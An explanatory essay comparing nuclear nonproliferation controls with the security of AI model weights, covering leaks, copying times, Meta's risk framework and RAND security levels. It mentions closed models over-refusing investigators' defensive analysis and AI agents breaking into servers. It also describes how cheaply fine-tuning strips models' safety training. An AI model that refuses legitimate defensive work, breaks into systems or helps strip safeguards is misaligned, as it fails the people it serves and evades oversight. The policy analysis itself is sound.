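Governments also try to keep other states from getting plants that make fissile material. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and that year exporting countries drew up a "trigger list" of goods that they would sell only under IAEA safeguards. They also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, but members write them into their own export laws.

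EDAM (2012), a Turkish think tank, reproduced the group's stricter text on enrichment and reprocessing. Under that text, suppliers should authorise the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, or the equipment and technology for them, only if the buyer meets every condition on a list. The first is that it belongs to the NPT and fully complies with it. Suppliers should be especially careful with a country if several governments have already refused to supply firms based there.

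The controls also cover some non-nuclear materials. States with an Additional Protocol report when they export more than 30 tonnes of very pure graphite to any one country in a year, and the threshold for heavy water is much lower. Graphite is on the list because a reactor can use it to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, which is why Szilard wanted to keep Fermi's 1940 measurement of its neutron absorption secret.

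IAEA safeguards are meant to catch a government that diverts its own nuclear material, while physical protection, such as fences, guards and alarms, is meant to stop thieves and saboteurs. Each government runs its own system of physical protection. An international convention covers the protection of nuclear material, and the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014) describes how outside experts review a country's arrangements. No international inspectorate has the authority over these arrangements that the IAEA has over material accounts.

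### The work stored in enriched uranium

All these controls rely on the effort that enrichment takes, which engineers measure in separative work units (SWU). The number depends only on the share of uranium-235 in the starting material (the feed), the product and the waste (the tails), so a textbook calculation requires no information about the plant or its machines.

The formula starts with a value function, where x is the share of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm:

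V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)]

For P kilograms of product, F of feed and T of tails, the separative work is:

SWU = P × V(product) + T × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Making one kilogram of 90 per cent uranium from natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, with tails at 0.3 per cent, takes (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of feed, because the feed must contain as much uranium-235 as the product and tails combined. About 217 kilograms end up as tails. The values of V are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass, adding the product and tails, and subtracting the feed gives about 193 SWU.

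If the uranium is already at 60 per cent, the feed is (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.60 − 0.003), or 1.5 kilograms, and V for the feed is 0.081. The same calculation then gives 4.5 SWU.

Making 1.5 kilograms of 60 per cent uranium from natural uranium takes about 188 SWU. Enriching it further takes another 4.5, which matches the earlier total of 193. Nearly 98 per cent of the work has therefore been done by the time the uranium reaches 60 per cent, and whoever holds that material benefits from the work without having to own the plant that did it.

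Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because it consists mainly of removing uranium-238, and there is far more of that at the start. Holdren, a physicist who advised President Obama on science, writes in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* that fuel for an ordinary power reactor is only 5 per cent uranium-235, but producing it takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. This is why safeguards on reactor fuel matter, and why denaturing uranium causes less delay than one would expect from the percentages.

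Someone who steals enriched uranium gets the benefit of expensive enrichment work, just as someone who steals an AI model's weights gets the benefit of its training. Unlike the weights, the uranium cannot be copied.

### Centrifuges and the case against supply control

The 1946 board's doubt about enrichment plants proved well founded. A gas centrifuge spins uranium in gaseous form so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, and it can enrich uranium without a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, argued that centrifuges had already removed the technical barrier to proliferation. Kemp based the argument on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British studies.

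He claims that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled parts, and that a secret centrifuge plant is extremely hard to detect. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources that many or most developing countries could now match. Access to technology was a real constraint until the 1970s and 1980s. The methods stayed the same, but states' general engineering ability kept rising. MIT News summarised the historical finding as showing that current policy would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes.

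If Kemp is right, control of enrichment worked as long as most countries lacked the industrial ability to enrich uranium, and it weakened as their industries improved. AI chips are the chokepoint in AI that corresponds to centrifuges, and control of them could weaken in the same way.

Pakistan is the case usually cited against supplier controls. In the early 1970s A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan bought many of the parts abroad. It tested its first weapons in 1998. From the late 1980s Khan's network used the purchasing operation to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya, through workshops and middlemen in several countries. Western intelligence services tracked the network for some time before a cargo of centrifuge parts bound for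 Libya was seized in 2003. Khan confessed on television the next year.

The network shows that determined sellers could get round the suppliers' club. It is weaker evidence for Kemp's larger claim, because its customers bought what he thinks they could have made at home, though buying may have been quicker. But Libya failed even with bought centrifuges, so having the technology within "technical reach" evidently doesn't mean that a badly run state can get a plant working. Of the network's three known customer states, only North Korea has the bomb, and its first bomb used plutonium from its own reactor.

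North Korea is a different kind of failure, because accountancy worked well there. It joined the NPT, and in 1992 the IAEA found that it was hiding how much nuclear material it had produced. Diplomacy, aid and sanctions over the next fourteen years did not stop the programme, and North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in 2006.

Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, replied to Kemp in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He called Kemp's research intelligent and thorough, but did not expect one article to settle the argument over supply and demand that had divided American specialists since 1945.

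Kemp's history may understate the value of supply controls for at least two reasons. First, his cases are all countries that tried to develop centrifuges. They show how hard development is for a determined government, but leave out governments that looked at the cost and never started. Second, export controls also help intelligence services detect programs, because a state that buys abroad leaves orders, shipments and middlemen for them to find, as Khan's network did. Controls are least useful against the country Kemp worries about most, which builds everything itself and makes no purchases that anyone would notice.

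So the disagreement is about how many states could build enrichment plants secretly and without outside help, and how many of those states want a bomb. The number that could is probably growing, but the number that also want a bomb looks small.

### States that decided against it

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country able to build a nuclear bomb had yet resisted the temptation. Only three countries had one then. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that between 15 and 25 states might have nuclear arms in the 1970s. According to Asterisk, he was drawing on a secret study that named eight countries likely to acquire them within a decade.

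Four of the eight (China, Israel, India and South Africa) eventually built weapons, while Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany did not. Japan and Germany later built their own enrichment plants, so a lack of technology cannot be what holds them back today. After India's test, the Central Intelligence Agency counted ten more countries that might follow. Only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have acquired the bomb since, and South Africa later dismantled its six warheads.

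Robichaud's political explanation for this restraint has four parts:

- The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that went without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union held back its own allies in Eastern Europe.
- Safeguards and export rules made a programme slower, dearer and easier to discover.
- Governments that tried anyway risked sanctions or attack. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007.
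- A norm took hold. The NPT now has 191 signatories, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean joined a treaty that keeps the region free of nuclear weapons.

The second item connects the supply and demand explanations, because limiting supply can also reduce demand. A rule that adds five years and a serious risk of discovery to a weapons programme may not stop a determined government, but it can dissuade an undecided one. We cannot tell how many governments were undecided, because we cannot observe the Cold War without export controls.

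The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that countries with civilian nuclear power have rarely gone on to build bombs, which is partial evidence against the idea that technical ability drives proliferation. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, he argues that a civilian programme creates political pressure against building them. It attracts more scrutiny, and it makes a country dependent on foreign suppliers, so the country has more to lose from sanctions. He does not treat this record as a guarantee, and several countries now planning reactors, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, are in dangerous regions.

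Kemp reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks policy should return to addressing the reasons governments want the bomb, since technology controls will no longer prevent proliferation. Robichaud is less pessimistic about controls and thinks they have held up surprisingly well, even against Khan's network.

### Iran

Iran is the best current test of both explanations because it has been close to a bomb for years, yet there is no public evidence that it has built one. It bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network, belongs to the NPT, and has always denied wanting a weapon. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, capped its enrichment at 3.67 per cent. Iran began stockpiling uranium enriched to 60 per cent in April 2021, according to Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable*.

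The IAEA calculated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent on the eve of the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025. That contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium* (Goldston 2026) puts the separative work already done to produce it at 55,330 SWU, about half the total for all of Iran's enriched uranium. Enriching the whole stock to 90 per cent would take another 564 SWU. Holdren's comparable figure is 1,500 SWU, because he assumes a slightly purer product and waste with much less uranium-235 left in it. On either estimate, the remaining enrichment is between 1 and 3 per cent of the total work needed to reach 90 per cent.

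Before June 2025, IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew about, at Natanz and Fordow. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. The table shows the situation according to the IAEA's confidential report of 13 November 2026, as described by news organisations that saw it, and adds Goldston's point about centrifuge manufacturing.

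| What inspectors need to check | Before June 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium at up to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg | Location and condition unverified |
| Less enriched uranium | 8,599.6 kg | Whereabouts unknown |
| Bombed plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan | Regular inspections | No access |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Declared, first visit planned for 13 June 2025 | Exact location and contents unknown |
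| Power reactor at Bushehr | Under inspection | Inspectors visited in September |
| Centrifuge manufacturing | Monitoring ended in February 2021 | Unknown |

The IAEA's first visit to the new Isfahan plant was scheduled for the day the bombing started, so it never took place, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026). Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency is "increasingly concerned" about that plant. In June its director general, Rafael Grossi, described a widespread impression that the 60 per cent stock was still near there. That is much weaker evidence than an inspection, and the agency's formal position is that it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing.

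Grossi also wrote that the IAEA had lost "continuity of knowledge" more than a year earlier, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). This is the unbroken chain of seals, cameras and visits that lets inspectors confirm that today's material is the same as last month's. Once the chain breaks, inspectors can repair it only by finding and measuring the uranium again. If Iran let them in, they could still weigh what is there and compare it with 440.9 kilograms to see whether any was missing. No such check exists for a computer file, because copying it leaves the original complete.

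The air strikes could destroy enrichment plants, but most of the enrichment work those plants had done had already gone into the stockpile. The public does not know how much of that stockpile Iran can reach or how many centrifuges survived. Holdren judges that nobody outside government can say how long Iran would now need to produce weapon-grade material.

In March 2026 Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said he had offered to dilute the country's 60 per cent enriched uranium to a lower enrichment. Goldston thought this well worth bargaining for, because it would undo years of Iran's enrichment work. But talks about limits on the nuclear programme never began, and in November President Trump suggested that ending the war did not require a deal.

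Iran's reasons for keeping inspectors out matter for the whole system. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to bomb its facilities, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for attacks. Both campaigns of attacks did follow critical IAEA findings. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in twenty years.

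Supply control did not keep Iran from enriching uranium. Under its safeguards, the IAEA measured the enriched uranium to a tenth of a kilogram until Iran was bombed. Whether Iran now builds a weapon depends partly on what survived underground and partly on whether its leaders still think they are better off without one. Holdren has no doubt that the attacks have given them more reason to want one.

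## What does someone gain by obtaining a model's weights?

A weights file consists of large tables of numbers. It holds the result of a training run, much as enriched uranium holds the work of enrichment. Small companion files describe how the tables fit together and how the model cuts text into pieces. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published these details for Kimi K3, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters, in 93 layers. Most of the weights belong to groups called experts. For each piece of text, the model uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, so only about 104 billion weights are in use at a time.

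What a model learns in training is spread across all its weights, so no single weight means anything by itself. Anyone with suitable machines can run Kimi K3, even though NVIDIA, the chip maker, lists the size and sources of the model's training data as undisclosed.

Someone with a copy of Kimi K3's weights can use the model, alter it and pass it on, but could not repeat the training run that made it. Libya was in the opposite position, with instructions for a bomb but no material to make one.

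Someone who obtains a model's weights can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train. The French company Mistral says it trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Mistral published the weights on 29 October 2026, and every example in its documentation runs the model on eight chips, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*.

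### How long a copy takes

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights. At one byte each, that makes a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The time to copy it is the size divided by the speed of the connection:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

That is 2 hours and 13 minutes at one gigabit per second, a speed that many households can buy.

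Published file sizes can be used to check the rule of one byte per weight. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, measured the files of Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, at 958.52 gigabytes, or almost one byte per weight. Willison (2026) gives 1.56 terabytes for Kimi K3, little more than half of what the rule predicts, because Moonshot stores most of Kimi K3's weights in four bits, or half a byte. At half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The rest is presumably parts that need more precision.

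| Model | Weights | File size | Copying time at 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 0.96 TB | 2 h 8 min | 13 min |
| Mistral Large 4 (2026) | about 1 trillion | 1 TB, at one byte each | 2 h 13 min | 13 min |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion | 1.56 TB | 3 h 28 min | 21 min |

A kilogram of weapon-grade uranium can be in only one place at a time and can be used in only one bomb, so ten groups that divided the 25 kilograms needed for a first-generation weapon would each have too little to build one. Model weights can be copied, so all ten could have the whole model, and each could supply it to others.

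### What happens to the built-in protections

According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used its model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and said it had banned and reported the accounts. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its machines. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware avoids the developer's filters and monitoring.

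A model's refusals come with its weights, but whoever holds the weights can change how the model responds. The best-known cost figure is for Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of its 70-billion-weight chat version for under $200 of compute. Another team did something similar with about a hundred examples.

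Newer protections have not lasted much better. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) presents a different way of training a model to behave safely and tests whether further training undoes it. The researchers trained the protected models on 400 more conversations, varying the share of harmful ones, and then gave them 40 harmful requests, running each version three times. The extra training removed the new protections, even when all 400 conversations were harmless. The test was small and used Llama 3 8B, a modest model from 2024, but Qi and colleagues had already found that harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. A company that adapts an open-weight model for its own work may therefore remove some of the protections by accident.

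Jain and colleagues offered an explanation in 2023, finding that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" over them. A little more training then brings those abilities back. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) concludes that no known method definitively stops others from training open weights for harmful purposes, and that earlier attempts to make weights resist such training fail under systematic evaluation.

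Most users will never try to remove a model's protections. Bengio and colleagues point out that many people lack the skill or incentive to do so, and worry mainly about highly motivated attackers. But someone else may already have removed the protections for them. CBS News reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the usual search term for copies with the refusals taken out. Many of these are probably versions of the same few models, so the number is a better measure of demand than of how many different models people have altered. The head of Mindgard, a company that sells AI security, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a copy.

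A developer's test results describe the model as released. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, the highest rate it measured among open models. That rate helps predict how the model will behave when a company runs it as delivered, but it gives almost no information about how it will behave after an attacker has altered it.

Bengio and colleagues also write that someone with open weights can search them for weaknesses that similar closed models share. Searching a closed model from outside is harder because its developer controls and monitors access.

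Legitimate users also gain from the lack of restrictions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators found that leading closed models refused to help analyze the attack because they misclassified the work as an attack itself, so the investigators used open-weight models for part of the investigation. That same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that he thought open weights were at least as likely to make protection harder as to make it easier.

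Zhan and colleagues removed the protections from a closed model through the fine-tuning service its developer sold. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that the difference between open and closed models is smaller than people think, because fine-tuning and distillation can also strip the protections from closed ones. But the developer of a closed model can shut down the service or ban the customer, whereas anyone with an altered copy of open weights can keep it for as long as they want.

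### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals exposes abilities it learned in training, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. In the most thorough public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.

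Their filter worked in two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list drawn from about 24,000 biology papers. More than 90 per cent of documents passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts selected which flagged documents to drop. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training set.

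The researchers could not responsibly test for real weapons knowledge, so they used a public set of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. When the filtered models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no measurable loss.

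The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of biology text. Protections added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps, so this was more than a tenfold improvement.

The filter did not help against an attacker who supplied the missing text, because the filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. A technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics did block this attack, and combining it with filtering gave the best results overall. But no defence the team tried withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. However, a person who already has the passage may not need the model to read it to them.

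The result is less reassuring against a state than against a hobbyist. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours, which is a serious effort for a hobbyist but trivial for a state. The experiment doesn't show what an attack using ten thousand chip-hours would achieve. The models were also far smaller and weaker than the leading ones, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50 per cent on the biology questions. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the rest of its training data.

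A filtered model is more like partly enriched uranium than denatured fuel, because the holder has to do the remaining work. But the comparison works only where dangerous knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge. That is probably possible in parts of biology. Breaking into computers, though, draws on the same skills as writing and repairing software, so it is hard to see what a filter could remove without ruining the model's ability to program. Filtering is also of little use to a developer that builds a dangerous model to study its dangerous abilities.

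### Two leaks

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also share pieces of it with others, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take copies down, and some did. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risks before releasing the model.

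A Mistral model leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model with 70 billion weights on Hugging Face under the name "miqu". People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic" employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old Mistral model. He added that the copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from. A watermark may help a company find the person responsible, but it doesn't remove the copies or prevent their use.

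Neither company could have recalled its model. A takedown notice can get the files removed from a website, but people who have already downloaded them keep complete, working copies, and nobody has a list of who they are. When police recover stolen uranium, the thief no longer has it, but when they seize a stolen hard drive, they cannot rule out that the thief copied it first.

The LLaMA leak also changed less than people feared. Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for most commercial uses in July 2023. Both leaked models were weak by the standards of 2026, so although the leaks show that weights cannot be recalled, they are poor evidence of what would happen if a dangerous model leaked. The Mistral case is a better warning about how a leak starts, because the company had deliberately given the customer access.

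Weights spread even faster after an official release. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies already offering it through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different providers. The licence requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using Kimi K3 commercially, but it gives Moonshot no control over someone who ignores it.

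MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who holds that a ban on published weights would fail because people share them "globally in minutes", though the largest models take closer to a few hours on an ordinary connection. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a few websites and run them on a few cloud services, which a government can regulate. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, as with other illegal goods, and ordinary companies would avoid it, which would probably greatly reduce the number of users. It would do least to stop the people who most want to use the model for harm, since one surviving copy is enough to supply them.

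### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a history in which building a nuclear bomb requires no scarce material in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Szilard realises in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes" and asks what Szilard, or a government, could do about it.

Secrecy fails first. If Szilard does not explain the danger, his colleagues have no reason to stop publishing, but explaining it spreads the idea. If he persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics, sacked physicists and students try to guess why, and some guess right. One of them shows off by telling a friend, or publishes because he thinks the ban is wrong. Foreign scientists discover the idea independently. Before long any inventive science student can work it out.

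Controlling the materials would also fail if nuclear weapons could be made from glass, metal and batteries, because these are everywhere. Bostrom thinks governments would try anyway after a few cities were destroyed, using confiscation, informers and brutal punishments, and that this would be the optimistic outcome. He concludes that we were lucky that nuclear weapons are hard to make.

Bostrom estimates the number of attackers by multiplying the number of people able to attack by the share who want to. If ten million people could build a weapon and one in a hundred thousand wished to use it, there would be a hundred attackers. The harm each one could do also matters. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen capable of killing billions in the same time, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be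 destroyed within a few years.

Leaked weights resemble easy nukes in that someone who has the secret needs no scarce material to use it. Running a model takes chips, but data centers around the world already have suitable chips that their owners rent out. Altered copies also let more people misuse a model.

The biggest difference between a model's weights and the secret in Bostrom's story about easy nukes is that nobody can work out a trillion numbers by thinking. Bostrom's secret is an idea that a spy can memorize and a student can rediscover, whereas a company has to do its own training run to rediscover a model. A developer can also announce that it has built something dangerous without giving it away, which Szilard could not do, although rivals would then learn that it is possible. Secrecy about weights therefore has a better chance of working than secrecy about easy nukes would have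 had.

The advantage may not last long, though. O'Brien and colleagues, citing earlier studies, put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones in ability. If that holds, others will reach the same level with their own training runs, and keeping the original weights secret will matter only if those developers keep their weights secret too.

The other difference is the harm. Nobody has shown that any existing model lets an ordinary person destroy a city, and most of what people do with open weights is harmless or useful. Whether AI is moving towards Bostrom's scenario is disputed. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warned against making policy from extreme and very unlikely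 cases. Asking for data is reasonable when harms build up gradually, but it is less useful for a leak, because the data would arrive only after the weights had spread. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the world isn't vulnerable in this way.

### What the file leaves out

A weights file does not come with the chips to run it, which for the largest models means a server with several expensive processors.

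The weights also don't include the software that developers build around a model. This hardly matters for an open-weight release, because the developer publishes instructions and other companies provide the rest. A thief who takes a closed model may get the weights without the program that runs them, or without the tools that let the model search the web, write to files and run its own code. Skilled engineers could rebuild most of this, but it would take time, and the stolen model might perform worse than the original until they finished.

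The holder also doesn't get the developer's later corrections or new models. The holder can fine-tune the copy, but a big improvement may need another large training run. A stolen model therefore loses its advantage as free models catch up. If free models are six to twelve months behind, the thief gains up to a year, about as much time as Soviet spies are thought to have saved their country in building the bomb. The gain is larger if the model has an ability that every developer decides to withhold.

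Finally, the holder has to know how to use the model. A user with no training in a subject may not know what to ask, and cannot easily tell a correct answer from a mistake stated confidently. In a demonstration that MacCarthy describes, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked it how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model answered, but somebody with no laboratory experience would have had no way of knowing whether the answer was right.

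## Can a developer build a dangerous model and keep it unreleased?

Nobody can recall weights once they have spread, so a cautious developer might train a dangerous model, study it, and never publish it. Several companies' rules permit this. These rules rely on the model staying unreleased, which depends on how well the company guards the weights, whom it lets use the model, and how long it keeps the weights.

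### What Meta's rules permit

Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model it rated "high" risk and would stop developing one it rated "critical," at least temporarily. During the pause, it would try to reduce the risk to moderate and look for remaining barriers between an attacker and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would reassess the model. Otherwise, it would not resume development until it had adequate mitigations.

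Meta could keep improving a "high" model, on the assumption that it stayed with the core research team. Meta's definition of "critical" also rested on the assumption that a model would stay where Meta put it, because a model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Read literally, that definition could exclude a model that Meta never planned to deploy, no matter how useful the model would be to a thief.

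Meta replaced this framework in April 2026. In the change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The second change is mostly one of wording, since the old rules in effect also let Meta release a model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. The first change does loosen the rules. But Meta also made the critical level easier to reach, by changing the test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack to whether its continued development could "substantially contribute" to one. More models should therefore qualify as critical, but with milder consequences.

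The new version no longer treats an unreleased model as harmless. Meta's definition of critical risk for chemical and biological weapons now includes help that a model could give an attacker before full deployment, and it lists theft of the weights, internal use and the model's own actions as possible routes.

Meta does not claim it could always prevent such a theft. At the critical level, it promises to protect the weights only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", a qualification it omits at the high level. The qualification is honest, since no company can promise to stop every attacker, but it makes the promise weakest for the most dangerous models. Meta also writes that restricting access to the weights as tightly as a critical model requires is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", because a wider team has to work with the model.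 If that is right, a developer can't keep improving a dangerous model while it is locked away.

Studying a model creates additional dangerous files. To find the limits of what a model can do, Meta tests it without mitigations and may train a version that never refuses. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, it also trains the model on the dangerous subject itself. These test copies can be more dangerous than anything the company would release, and they need at least as much protection as the original.

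A developer also cannot always avoid building a dangerous model, because it may not discover what the model can do until training is nearly finished. Meta estimates a new model's abilities by comparing it with similar models and tests it during training, but it typically repeats the tests near the end. A developer surprised by those later results already has the weights, which it can guard or delete.

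Companies often keep a model closed for only a while. Muse Spark, which Meta launched in April 2026, was its first AI model without open weights (The Decoder, *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*). On 15 October, Meta published the weights of a version with 816 billion parameters (CNA, *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*). It is keeping a newer and more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as the reasons the company generally does not open its most advanced technology (TechCentral.ie, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). This general policy doesn't show that Wonder crossed a risk threshold. Security around Muse Spark had to hold for about six months, whereas security around a model too dangerous ever to release has to hold for as long as the file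 exists.

### Five levels of security

The usual standard for judging how secure weights are comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation. Sella Nevo and colleagues focused on weights because a thief who has them needs little else to misuse the model. The thief would still need compute for inference and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), but it may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights.

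Nevo and colleagues sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined five security levels to match.

| Security level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

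*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct kinds of attack. Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, about how feasible each kind was for each class of attacker. The published scores are rough averages of their answers, which sometimes differed sharply. A company's security level is therefore a judgement about which attackers it could probably keep out, and nobody has tested most of these defences against a determined state.

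On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. It cited two unnamed people, according to a Reuters account carried by the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded. If the report is right, the two companies can expect to stop most criminals and perhaps a disloyal employee, but should not count on stopping a state that makes a serious attempt. A company's overall level may not apply to every model, though, because the company could keep one on isolated machines under much tighter rules than its commercial products.

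Encryption helps protect stored files, but it may be getting weaker. In the same week, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though the NSA and other officials did not think the risk was immediate or widespread. A thief who steals an encrypted model file can keep it until someone finds a way to read it, although the model may be too old to matter by then.

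### What the lack of known thefts can show

When RAND published its report in 2024, the public knew of one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. These were Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked. Both leaks became known because somebody posted the files on a public website. A state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it because the original file would still be there.

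Suppose a state had stolen weights five times and each theft had a 10 per cent chance of becoming public. The chance that none had become public would be 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. If each theft had a 50 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance would be only 3 per cent. So the lack of known state thefts is reassuring only to someone who already thinks such thefts usually become public.

There is some reason to think that public reports don't cover every attack. RAND listed a few advanced forms of attack without public evidence of their use, because several experts testified that states had used them. Those attacks were on computer systems in general and not necessarily on AI companies, but the testimony shows that people in the field know of operations the public has never heard about.

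Model weights have rarely reached the public without the developer's consent. This is the important fact for anyone worried about amateurs, because they can't get the weights until somebody posts them.

### Guarding a file and guarding a uranium store

Taking inventory can reveal a theft of uranium but not a theft of weights, so a developer's security staff have to use logs and alarms to catch the copying while it happens.

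Dividing uranium among several stores limits what a thief can take from any one of them, but each data center that holds a full copy of a model's weights is another place to steal the whole model, and the model is only as secure as the worst-guarded site. A company that sells access to its model needs many copies, because each group of chips that answers requests has to hold the weights or a share of them. RAND also points out that customers expect such a model to be available online at all times, which limits how far the company can isolate it. A uranium store, by contrast, can stay locked for months.

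Because an unreleased model has no customers, its developer can keep a single copy on machines with no outside connection, which would make the model much more like uranium in a vault. But companies want to use their best models themselves, and every team that uses the model makes it harder to isolate.

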